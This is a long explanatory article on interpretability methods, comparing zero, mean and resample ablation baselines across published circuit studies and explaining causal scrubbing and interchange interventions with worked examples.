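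They then ran a similar experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One of the exceptions, a negative name mover, had a clearly curved response. It seems to depend on a second negative name mover, and when the researchers added that head to the core, the response became nearly straight (a line explained 97% of the variation, up from 41%). This dependence plausibly explains the curve, but ten heads in one model are a small sample, and which heads pass depends somewhat on the details of the fit. When the researchers left out the measurements at the clean dose, two of the later heads no longer passed, and a head that the core can't influence now passed.

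The results are also limited because the main experiments cover a single task, read at a single token. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the law doesn't describe zero ablation in the 6-and-4 example. The half doses lie between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might predict them equally well. The researchers chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere.

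Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components may switch on only under ablation, but their fit would be poor at finding one. M3 contributes nothing at +1 and −1 and a lot at 0, so the best straight line through those three points is flat, and M3 would count as a unit that doesn't follow the law. Seven of the 13 units that failed had slopes near zero. Most of these may not respond to the core, but a flat line isn't enough to show that.

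Which account is right matters for circuit tests, because a counterweight on its own is a less serious problem for a circuit hypothesis than a backup. Suppose a component adds 4 to the right answer's lead and a counterweight takes 1 away in response. Mean ablation removes both effects, so the lead falls by 3. This understates the component's direct effect but correctly measures the model's overall loss. With a real backup such as M3, ablation can show no loss for a component that the model uses on every input.

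### Why OpenAI used mean ablation

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, uses mean ablation despite Redwood Research's objections. It studies small transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which should make circuits easier to read. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string.

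For each task, an optimiser searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at or below a target, usually 0.15. It learned which nodes (single neurons or channels) to keep, and every other node was fixed at its mean over the training data. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

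The researchers' main argument for ablating to the mean is that activation patching, or paired resampling, lets a circuit leave out too much. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string so that it can continue with ".add" or "+=". Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, but the name differs between pairs. Patching in an activation from the paired prompt therefore preserves the name, and the circuit can omit whatever copies the name to the end of the prompt. Averaging over all the training data removes the name, so the circuit has to include that step. In early experiments, patching made good scores easier to reach, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

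The test was easier to pass with paired resampling than with mean ablation, but harder to pass with the resampling that causal scrubbing requires, which draws on the whole training distribution. The pool of replacement activations mattered more here than whether the researchers averaged them.

They also answer Redwood Research's objections by arguing that unnatural values matter only if the circuit depends on the excluded nodes. Even then, they argue, such values should lower the circuit's score much more often than they raise it, so the test would tend to underrate the circuit. This is reasonable for a circuit that someone chose before testing. It is less reassuring when an optimiser tries many combinations of nodes and keeps whichever scores best, because it would select a rare combination in which the unnatural values raise the score.

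To guard against lost variation, they also tested whether the circuit was necessary, and performance collapsed without it. They say this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and the three-module example shows why the risk remains. Suppose the optimiser keeps M1 and M3 and wrongly drops M2. Ablating M1 and M3 destroys performance because nothing can replace M1, so the necessity test gives the expected result and doesn't reveal that M2 is missing.

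The researchers concede that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, and they expect full confidence in a circuit to require some version of that test.

One of their circuits has support that doesn't depend on a baseline. It determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the signal. The researchers tested this on the unablated model, which did wrongly close long nested lists with a single bracket. An unmatched bracket in a code comment caused the opposite mistake. Both errors follow from the explanation, and it is hard to see why they would occur if the circuit were an artefact of pruning.

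### A circuit for a task the model doesn't do

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeats the method on two-layer models trained on short stories. It confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these circuits look interpretable, but gives four reasons to doubt that they show what the full model does.

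The most striking example is a nonsense task. The ordinary task is to complete "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" if the name is male. In the nonsense version, the right completion is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The optimiser found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, so the real behaviour is easier to find. But the full model presumably never learned the nonsense task, so the pruned model performs it even though there is no behaviour in the full model for the circuit to explain.

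In the circuit for the ordinary task, an attention head gives equal weight to every earlier word, whereas in the full model it attends strongly to the name. The pruned model can still do the task because its remaining nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the sentence still carries the name's gender. Some nodes also change their role. In the pruned model, one node detects the gender of the first name, but in the full model, its activation at the position where the prediction happens doesn't depend on that name.

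The last evidence comes from inputs outside the pruning data. The pruning prompts resembled "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. The researcher pruned one model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits failed when both people had the same gender, as one would expect if they chose the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model got 81% of those prompts right, so it can't have relied on that rule.

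All of this evidence comes from circuits pruned with zero ablation. The researcher chose it because it usually gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI used mean ablation. The researcher later suggested that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. The results therefore count directly against pruning with zero ablation. They also raise a doubt about pruning with mean ablation, because the optimiser can choose nodes just as freely.

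A commenter on the post seems to be from the OpenAI team, since they compare the results with "our experiments". They welcome the work and call the evidence about nodes and attention patterns that change their behaviour "very crisp". They were surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because OpenAI's experiments had generally found the opposite. They don't dispute the conclusion that the circuits can be unfaithful.

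### How pruning can find another route

Normalisation may be part of the explanation. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then scales up what remains, so a few nodes can have much more influence than in the full model. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its full-model values, the circuits needed many more nodes. Fixing the scaling improved the circuits' performance on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another, so normalisation can't be the only problem.

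Another comment, from a researcher who works on splitting a network's weights into simpler parts, suggests a more general cause. In a large network, an optimiser can select nodes to remove that each matter individually, but whose removal effects cancel out or add up to whatever output is required.

A test can pass although the excluded nodes matter if their effects cancel. Suppose the circuit adds 1 to the right answer's lead, and two excluded nodes add 4 and −4. The full model's lead is 1. Setting both excluded nodes to zero also gives a lead of 1, so the circuit passes, although removing either node alone would change the lead by 4. Nonsense answers can arise in a similar way. If a few nodes slightly raise the score for "when" and others lower it a lot, the optimiser can make the model output "when" by removing the nodes that lower it.

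The commenter proposes ablating a chosen subset of the excluded nodes instead of all of them at once. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and a second optimiser, the adversary, chooses which of the others to ablate to make the loss as high as possible. In the example, the adversary would ablate the node that adds 4 and leave the node that adds −4, so the lead would fall to −3 and the circuit would fail. Ablating random subsets would also catch this case, since exactly one of the two nodes would be missing half of the time. But when only a few harmful combinations exist among thousands of nodes, random choices may miss them.

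If the adversary could choose a different subset for every prompt, it might exploit random noise and make a good circuit fail the test. The commenter's group therefore makes it use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses an adversary of this kind to search for damaging weight ablations in a language model with about 67 million parameters.

An adversary that can only switch nodes between their normal value and a constant would still fail to show that M2 matters. Suppose the circuit is M1 and M3, so M2 is the only excluded module. If the adversary leaves M2 running, the model uses it and answers correctly. If the adversary sets M2 to zero, M3 takes over and the model still answers correctly. To show that M2 matters, the adversary would also have to be able to give it the wrong one of its two ordinary values, as resampling does half the time.

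## How much do published findings change when only the baseline changes?

It is easy to design a toy network in which two baselines give different results, but whether this happens with published findings has to be tested. The direct test is to keep the model, the prompts and the circuit fixed and change only the replacement values. Most such comparisons are checks that researchers ran on their own results, often in an appendix. The conclusion barely changes in some comparisons, while the score drops to zero in others.

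### Two hand-found circuits, tested again

Miller and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2024. They re-tested the 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and varied the replacement values (an average over 100 ABC prompts, or activations from individual ABC prompts), the units they replaced (whole heads, or single connections between components), and whether the test took account of the token positions the hypothesis specifies.

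Resampling gave lower scores than averaging. The difference was clear with whole heads (p = 0.00001) but not statistically significant with single connections. The baseline may still matter for connections in a way this experiment couldn't detect. Zhang and colleagues' later re-test points in the same direction.

Separately, testing connections instead of heads raised the scores substantially, even though it also cuts the links from circuit heads to places the hypothesis doesn't mention. The version closest to the written hypothesis, with single connections at the specified positions, had a median score well over 100%. Presumably the links it cut had been making the right name less likely on balance.

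The published 87% is therefore one value from a wide range. Some combinations gave more than 100% and others less than 0%, and Miller and colleagues think such scores would have made the original researchers much less confident or led them to a different circuit. But the baseline explains only part of that range. Even with the method fixed, scores were higher when the giver's name came first in the sentence, and scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points.

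The second re-test concerns the Docstring circuit, which completes a Python function's documentation and which Heimersheim and Janiak found in a four-layer attention-only model. They tested it by replacing the activations of whole heads with resampled ones and counting how often the model ranked the correct name first. When Miller and colleagues replaced single connections instead, the circuit did significantly better with mean activations than with resampled ones. They conclude that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit less if they had resampled connections, and more if they had used means for them.

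For IOI, the baseline made a significant difference for heads but not for connections, while for Docstring it clearly mattered for connections. No fixed correction would convert a score under one baseline into a score under the other. The Docstring reference inputs contain different argument names, so resampled connections may bring in names that compete with the right one, much as Babe Ruth's activations did in the athlete example.

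Mean ablation does not always preserve accuracy on the Docstring task. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, and tests the resulting circuits by paired resampling. When means were used instead, the Docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while the one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The paper therefore claims only that a small number of connections is enough when the rest of the model runs on a matched counterfactual, not that it is necessarily enough when the rest is inactive.

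### A small advantage that appears under one baseline

The baseline can also affect whether a small difference between circuits looks real. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the task is to continue a repeated sequence, so the model should output D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They used ACDC with paired resampling to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models.

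The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections. To test whether the difference mattered, the researchers started with the connections that all five conditions shared. They then added the connections that appeared in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition's prompts and on the other conditions' prompts. If the model handled rare words by a special mechanism, the extra connections should help mostly with rare words.

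Each cell below gives the rise on the condition's own prompts, then the rise on the others. The second column shows how much of the model the full circuits kept.

| Model | Connections kept | Paired resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.122 / 0.099 | 0.115 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.401 / 0.386 | 0.127 / 0.127 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.361 / 0.293 | 0.001 / 0.002 |
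| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.427 / 0.358 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.141 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.003 |

Under resampling, the connections helped their own condition slightly more than the others, and the difference was significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028). Under mean ablation, the difference was not significant in any model (p ≥ 0.093), and under zero ablation it almost vanished. The researchers conclude that the difference probably results from resampling rather than specialised computation.

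The evidence for this is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Under zero ablation, the three larger models performed near chance with or without the extra connections, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. In the smallest model, adding the connections reduced accuracy. Only Pythia-160M allows a reasonably clean comparison, and its two rises were equal.

Mean ablation doesn't remove the advantage either. In the three larger models, the estimated difference is bigger than under resampling (0.068 against 0.016 in Pythia-410M), although it isn't significant. In these models, performance with the shared connections alone had also fallen close to zero under mean ablation, so the researchers were measuring improvements from a very low starting point. It would be fairer to say that the advantage is established under one baseline and unresolved under the other two.

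The main conclusion, that the different-looking circuits do mostly the same job, depends less on this small difference. The rise on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the rise on the connections' own condition under resampling, and 66% to 96% under mean ablation. The largest model fell from 97% to 66%, so its result still supports the conclusion, but less strongly. A different search algorithm selected largely different connections, which also showed no consistent advantage.

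The researchers measured the effect of the units separately from the effect of the baseline. When they kept only the shared connections, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62. When they kept every outgoing connection from the same components, which is close to an ordinary test of whole heads and MLP blocks, accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99. In Miller and colleagues' IOI re-test, however, connections scored higher than whole heads. The choice of units can therefore raise or lower a score, and by as much as a change of baseline can.

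### Removing the circuit instead of the rest

All the tests so far overwrite what lies outside the circuit. Li and Subramani instead overwrite the circuit itself and measure how much accuracy the model loses. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks and another from individual MLP neurons, choosing the components with two gradient-based rankings, EAP-IG and RelP.

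They claim that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks matter for their own task but are not specific to it, because removing another task's circuit hurts performance on the task about as much. They also claim that circuits made of neurons are much more specific. In an appendix, they repeat the zero-ablation experiments, replacing zeros with means over the target task's corrupted prompts, computed separately at each token position.

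In the table, necessity is the extra accuracy lost from removing the circuit rather than a random set of the same size, divided by the model's original accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over models and tasks.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Gap, zero | Gap, mean |
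|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The appendix supports the claim that the conclusions hold. Across pairs of tasks, accuracy losses under the two baselines correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 (EAP-IG) or 0.80 (RelP) for neurons. More importantly, the contrast between the two kinds of circuit is far larger than any change in it from switching baselines. The largest shift in an average gap, from 29.4 to 36.1 points, strengthens the contrast.

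Individual results are less stable. The necessity of the RelP neuron circuits fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.49 to 0.36 in its instruction-tuned version. In Gemma 2 2B, the average specificity gap of the RelP neuron circuits rose from 17.9 to 29.3 points. Someone studying only one model or task could easily report a different number after changing the baseline, but would usually reach the same conclusion.

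The baselines might also agree because the circuits are so large that overwriting them ruins the output whatever the replacement is. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for a single prompt contained an average of 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Circuit size can't explain the agreement for neurons, where the circuits were a much smaller share of the model. Li and Subramani didn't repeat the experiments with resampling, so the result covers only zeros and means.

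### When the order of the candidates changes

A researcher who distrusts absolute scores might still rely on comparisons, such as a circuit doing better than a random set of heads. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) provide a test of such comparisons in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*. They wanted to adapt models to Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau, which have little training data, by retraining only the attention heads that classify sentiment. They looked for the heads that do this in Indonesian, a related language, then tested them on all five languages.

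They compared the circuit with three other sets of the same size: the heads with the most negative relevance scores, heads with scores near zero, and random heads from outside the circuit. They tested each set twice, once ablating all the other heads and once ablating only the heads in the set. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over the five languages, as percentages of the full model's accuracy.

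| Chosen heads | Accuracy kept, mean | Accuracy kept, zero | Accuracy lost, mean | Accuracy lost, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 90.9 | 64.0 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| Most negative relevance | 61.1 | 52.0 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| Near-zero relevance | 62.1 | 69.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Random outside circuit | 62.2 | 52.0 | 3.1 | −1.8 |

When the researchers kept only the set of heads being tested, the circuit performed best by a wide margin under mean ablation but worse than the near-zero heads under zero ablation. When they removed each set instead, removing the circuit did the most damage under both baselines. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuit ranked first on both tests, but under zero ablation it kept only 56.7% of the accuracy, compared with 54.6% for random heads.

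Nur'aini and colleagues regard removal as the more informative test under zero ablation, and suggest that high scores in the other test can come from redundancy or from silencing heads that interfere. That is plausible, since these near-zero heads could hardly be doing the task if removing them lowers performance so little. But the researchers had pruned the circuit with an objective that combined both tests under mean ablation, which gave it an advantage over the other sets there, so the mean-ablation result isn't a neutral reference point.

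Part of the reversal may also mean little. It is largest in Buginese, where the near-zero heads kept 93.4% of the accuracy and the circuit kept 59.5%. But all three comparison sets also kept 78% to 81% there under mean ablation. The full model may be only slightly more accurate in Buginese than a model that gives every sentence the same label, in which case a high percentage is easy to reach without classifying anything.

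Other work shows that neither zero ablation nor mean ablation reliably ranks circuits better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used a fixed pool of circuits of equal size, including a reference circuit, and counted how often the usual score ranked a circuit above one that did better on held-out behaviour. For IOI, the score put the reference and an alternative in the wrong order in 33.9% of comparisons under mean ablation, but in 3.9% under zero ablation.

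On a task from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, no baseline ranked the reference below a worse alternative. But when the alternatives were compared with each other, the error rate was 4.5% with resampling, 9.9% with means and 18.2% with zeros. Zero ablation was therefore riskier than mean ablation on this task, although it was safer on the other.

Some rankings change little when the baseline changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats its search for IOI's backup heads under four baselines: zeros, means, resampled activations, and random values with matching mean and spread. Its ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four, while ordinary single ablation ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means. The higher-scoring method also varied less, though this result covers only one circuit in one model.

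### One head and one feature

Changing the baseline can change the result even when the ablation is small. In May 2026, a hobbyist described an example on an online forum. They had trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a latent that responds when a word or phrase appears for the second time. They then ablated that layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences of the form A B … A and measured the latent's activation.

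| Head | Change with zeros | Change with means |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero ablation, head 3 appeared to drive the latent, and the hobbyist had half drafted a write-up presenting the pair as a circuit. None of these heads reduced the latent when mean-ablated. But ablating head 6 lowered a second latent, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% with either baseline.

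The results differ because one baseline removes only the variation in head 3's output, while the other also removes its average. Removing the variation raised the latent by 7%, and removing both left it 57% below normal, so the average output raises the latent by about 64 percentage points. The hobbyist treats the zero-ablation result as an artefact of an unnatural input. That may be right, but the latent could also depend on something that head 3 supplies on every sequence.

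The part of head 3's output that mean ablation preserves might be the repetition signal. The hobbyist averaged over the same artificial sequences, all of which contain a repeated token, so mean ablation would preserve at least part of such a signal. Replacing the head's output with an average over sequences without repetition would test this, and resampling from those sequences might too. The mean-ablation result rules out a claim about variation between the artificial sequences, but head 3 may still help detect repetition.

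This evidence is also very limited, since it comes from a forum post that covers one model, one layer and mainly one latent. The hobbyist reports that the qualitative result held for three autoencoders trained from different random seeds, but the percentages come from a single run. The case shows that a one-head claim can reverse, but it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

### Why some findings survive

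None of these studies directly tests what makes a finding robust, so any explanation has to be inferred from a few cases that differ in model, task and score. The number of ablated components is an obvious candidate. Suppose switching baselines shifts each ablated component's effect on some later quantity by 0.1. With 100 components, the total shift is 10 if the individual shifts all have the same sign, and typically about 1 if their signs are random. A nonlinear network can amplify this total shift.

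The Pythia results fit this, since zero ablation left nothing to measure in the three models whose circuits kept less than 10% of the connections. *Circuit Condensation* also reports that circuits that withstand a change of baseline generally keep most of the model, and that sensitivity seems to increase with the number of connections ablated. The sentiment experiment may be the closest to a controlled comparison. Removing the circuit from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ablates about 8% of its heads, and the circuit came first under both baselines. The order changed with the baseline when only the circuit was kept, which ablates the other 92%.

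Yet one sentiment test measures necessity and the other sufficiency, so the number of heads may not be the cause. The Pythia models differ in size and ability as well as in how much the researchers ablated. Head 3 in Gemma shows that baselines can disagree even when the ablated set is small. A better experiment would ablate larger and larger parts of one circuit's complement and record the size at which the baselines begin to disagree.

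The size of the average activation should matter when choosing between zero and mean ablation. For head 3, the average contributed about nine times as much as the variation. Guo and colleagues' measurements suggest that the average often dominates in sparse autoencoder latents too. But its size can't explain why mean and resample ablation disagree, because both preserve the average. The likelier causes of that disagreement are curvature and counterfactuals that push towards a different answer.

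Using a ranking instead of an absolute score only partly protects a finding from a change of baseline. The backup heads kept their ranking, but the sentiment heads and the IOI alternatives did not. A wide margin seems to protect better. The difference of about 30 points between neuron circuits and component circuits survived, while the two- or three-point advantage in the Pythia experiment became uncertain. But the margin has to be large relative to how much the choice of baseline can change the result, and a 57% drop under zero ablation was not large enough.

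How researchers chose the circuit may matter too. The Pythia, Docstring and sentiment circuits that did badly under a new baseline all came from procedures that optimised or selected for performance under another one. Such a procedure can drop a component if the replacement happens to supply what that component usually contributes. Circuits that people found by hand don't show this pattern. Researchers located the IOI and Docstring circuits largely by swapping activations between prompts, yet in Miller and colleagues' re-tests both could score higher with mean ablation than with resampling.

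Some researchers have begun to report dependence on the baseline as a result in itself. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes an audit that holds sets of heads fixed and measures their effect under removal and under patching in both directions. Its stated aim is to test how sensitive the effects are to the replacement values, without assuming that a single circuit exists independently of those values.

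## What must be resampled to test a full written explanation?

The tests described so far show whether the excluded parts of a model matter, or what happens without the included ones. A written explanation also describes what each included part computes. An ordinary ablation test gives the same result however a head is described, so a wrong description can pass just as a right one can. Wang and colleagues tested their description of the S-inhibition heads, but they designed those experiments by hand for that one group of heads.

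The swaps in *Causal scrubbing*, between activations that an explanation treats as interchangeable, provide a general procedure. The baseline then depends on the explanation.

### A head that carries only whether a number is even

Suppose a model reads a number from 0 to 99 and answers whether it is even. A researcher thinks that one head passes on the number's parity and nothing else that matters. If so, the head's activation on 36 should be interchangeable with its activation on any other even number. The researcher picks another even number at random, say 58, inserts the head's activation on 58 into the run on 36, and checks whether the answer changes.

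The head may encode much more than parity. If later layers ignore the rest, the swaps don't hurt the model's performance and the explanation passes. The test covers only the information the model uses, which may be less than what one could decode from the head.

Now suppose that the model must tell whether the number is divisible by 4, that it is always right, and that it relies entirely on this head. The researcher still claims that the head carries only parity. For an odd number, the replacement comes from another odd number, so the answer stays correct. For an even number, only half of the possible replacements give the same answer, so overall accuracy falls to 75%. Drawing replacements from all 100 numbers would give 62.5%, so the explanation accounts for a third of the gap between 62.5% and 100%. The explanation is right that the head carries parity, but it leaves out the information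 the model needs to tell which even numbers are divisible by 4.

If the researcher instead claimed that the head carries nothing relevant, any number could replace any other, and the test would be marginal resample ablation. If the claim were that the head carries the exact number, 36 could replace only itself, and the explanation would pass automatically. The test is therefore stricter when an explanation attributes less information to each component.

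### The algorithm

A hypothesis in *Causal scrubbing* consists of the model written as a graph of computations, a second graph whose variables people can understand (such as "is the number even?"), and a map from each of those variables to a node in the model's graph. Each variable gets its own node, and an arrow between two variables requires a connection between their nodes. The experimenter may first rewrite the model's graph, for example by splitting a head's output into two terms, as long as the model's outputs stay the same on every input in the dataset.

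We can add an earlier step to the explanation of the model that answers whether a number is even. An MLP layer supplies the number's last digit, and the head works out the parity from that digit. The procedure runs backwards from the output, with 36 as the clean input.

1. The output depends on the parity from the head, so draw a number with the same parity as 36, such as 58, for the head to represent.
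2. According to the explanation, nothing else that feeds the output matters. Take all of those activations from a random number, such as 7.
3. The head depends on the last digit from the MLP. Since 58 ends in 8, draw another number that ends in 8, such as 18, and run the MLP on it. Take the head's other inputs from another random number, such as 73.
4. Compute the head from these activations, and then the output from the head and the activations on 7.

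The right answer is still the one for 36, although no part of the model has processed 36. The experimenter repeats this for many clean inputs and averages the loss. If two paths lead back to the same component, the experimenter draws a separate input for each path. This effectively unfolds the model into a tree with a separate copy of the input at the end of each branch.

The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered:

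(L(shuffled) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(shuffled) − L(model)) × 100

L(model) is the intact model's loss, L(scrubbed) is its loss after the swaps, and L(shuffled) is the loss when the experimenter pairs the model's outputs with randomly chosen labels. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, and Redwood Research treats it as an aid for comparing losses rather than as a real fraction.

### Drawing unimportant activations together or separately

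In the example, one random number supplied everything unimportant to the output, and another supplied everything unimportant to the head. The experimenter could also have used one random number throughout, or a new one for every component, and each of these three choices tests a different claim.

An explanation might leave out two components, a and b, that the next layer adds together. As in an earlier example, a is 4 or 6 and b is always 10 − a. If the experimenter draws both from the same random input, the sum stays 10. If the experimenter draws them separately, the sum is 8 or 12 half the time. The two components together carry nothing about the input that matters, but the model still depends on their values coming from the same input.

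Separate draws therefore test a more specific claim. By default, Redwood Research uses one random input for all the unimportant inputs to a node and draws separately for different nodes, though a hypothesis may require a single random input throughout. *Causal scrubbing* gives two reasons in its appendix for not drawing every component separately. Doing so would make the result depend on how the model is divided into nodes, since an attention layer can be one node or several. It would also destroy correlations that the hypothesis was not meant to treat as unimportant.

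Separate draws can also improve the scrubbed model's performance. Suppose random interference with variance σ² reaches the output as two equal halves. Drawing the halves together preserves the original variance, but when they are drawn separately they partly cancel, and the variance falls to σ²/2. The scrubbed model then has less interference than the real one.

Redwood Research also proves that scrubbing is as random as the explanation allows. The inputs for the tree's branches must be chosen so that the variables feeding each step of the explanation occur in the same combinations, and with the same frequencies, as on ordinary data. Among the distributions that meet this condition, scrubbing produces the one with maximum entropy (the least predictable one). It therefore preserves the correlation between explained variables that feed the same step, and adds no dependence that the explanation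 doesn't require. As the interference example shows, the theorem doesn't imply that scrubbing does the greatest possible damage.

### A story about brackets

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The researchers' existing explanation was that two heads check whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and a third checks whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative when one reads the string from right to left.

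This version recovered 88% of the loss. The outputs of the two counting heads also depended on whether the string began with a closing bracket, and adding that to the heads' variable raised the score to 93%. The researchers then specified how the heads get their information.

| Explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Three heads, with two checking only the count | 88% |
| The same, with those two also checking the first bracket | 93% |
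| Adding how the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
| Adding how the depth head gets its information | 84% |
| Adding both | 72% |

The last three rows each build on the 93% version. The scores fell as the explanation became more specific, because it then permitted more swaps, often several layers deep. The final version could combine activations from up to 51 different strings in one run, 42 of them for the depth head. According to *Causal scrubbing*, the explanation is therefore subtly wrong in several ways.

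Adding detail to the explanation didn't always lower the score. In one variation, the researchers described the depth head's input more specifically, and the score rose from 77% to 84%. They attribute the rise to sampling correlated activations separately and don't think it reflects the quality of the explanation.

Even 72% is less impressive than it sounds. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, while always giving a 26% chance of "balanced", the proportion in the data, would have a loss of about 0.57. The percentage looks high because the intact model is very confident, so shuffling the labels gives a loss of 4.30. Redwood Research replies that the scrubbed model remains very confident even when it is wrong, and that it would probably beat a constant guess if its confidence were recalibrated. Its accuracy gives this some support, since it classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with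 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

### The usual story about induction

A well-known explanation of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, did worse under this method. If a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model should continue with "ley". In the standard account, a first-layer head records at the earlier "ley" that the previous token was "urs". A second-layer induction head at the new "urs" uses this record to find "ley" and copies it.

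*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) describes a test of this account in a two-layer, attention-only model. The account implies that the induction heads' queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and that their keys come from the head that marks the previous token. The researchers tested these three claims separately and then together, on web text ending in tokens for which induction tends to be useful.

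| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add what all first-layer heads typically contribute about the relevant token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Version 2, but treat three of those heads as reading only the current token when they feed queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

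The standard account was most clearly wrong about the queries. The induction heads matched on more than a single token, and seemed to respond more strongly when several tokens in a row matched. Three first-layer heads also attended to earlier copies of the current token. A copy has the same embedding, so their output was much the same as if they had attended to the current token itself. Version 4 includes this behavior. The researchers preferred it to version 3, which scored higher but was less specific about what the first layer does.

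In every row, the combined score is within 1.5 percentage points of the product of the other three scores. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. The faults seem to compound, with each one removing a share of what the others left. Testing the claims one at a time would therefore have made the explanation look much better than it was.

These percentages aren't comparable with those for brackets. Here 0% is the loss when the induction heads run on an unrelated text, which was 0.213, compared with 0.160 for the intact model. The test was also more limited than a full scrub. The researchers used the same unrelated text for every replacement in a given run, and their explained variables were the model's own activations. They tested which paths carry the information, but not whether an activation means, for instance, "the previous token was 'urs'".

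One of the method's authors commented a few months later that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" meant. They would have been inclined to accept an explanation with a score like 95% as basically correct, but they weren't sure whether the lower scores meant an explanation was nearly right or useless. They suggested also judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. According to another comment, the method has worked reasonably well on toy models, and an explanation of modular arithmetic held up quite well.

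### Changing the variable instead of preserving it

In causal scrubbing, every permitted swap preserves the value of the explained variable, so the behaviour should stay the same. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter changes the variable and predicts what the model will do instead. With the parity head, the experimenter would run the model on 36, insert the head's activation from 57, and expect the answer "odd".

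*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

- The base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the left pair matches, so the answer is False.
- The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Only the right pair matches, so the answer is again False.
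- The experimenter runs the network on the base input but takes the neurons for the right pair from the source. According to the algorithm, both pairs now match, so the network should answer True.

The network did answer True, although it answers False on both original inputs. This is strong evidence about what those neurons represent, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce the predicted answer repeatedly. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The network scored perfectly, but Geiger and colleagues had built it by hand to implement the algorithm.

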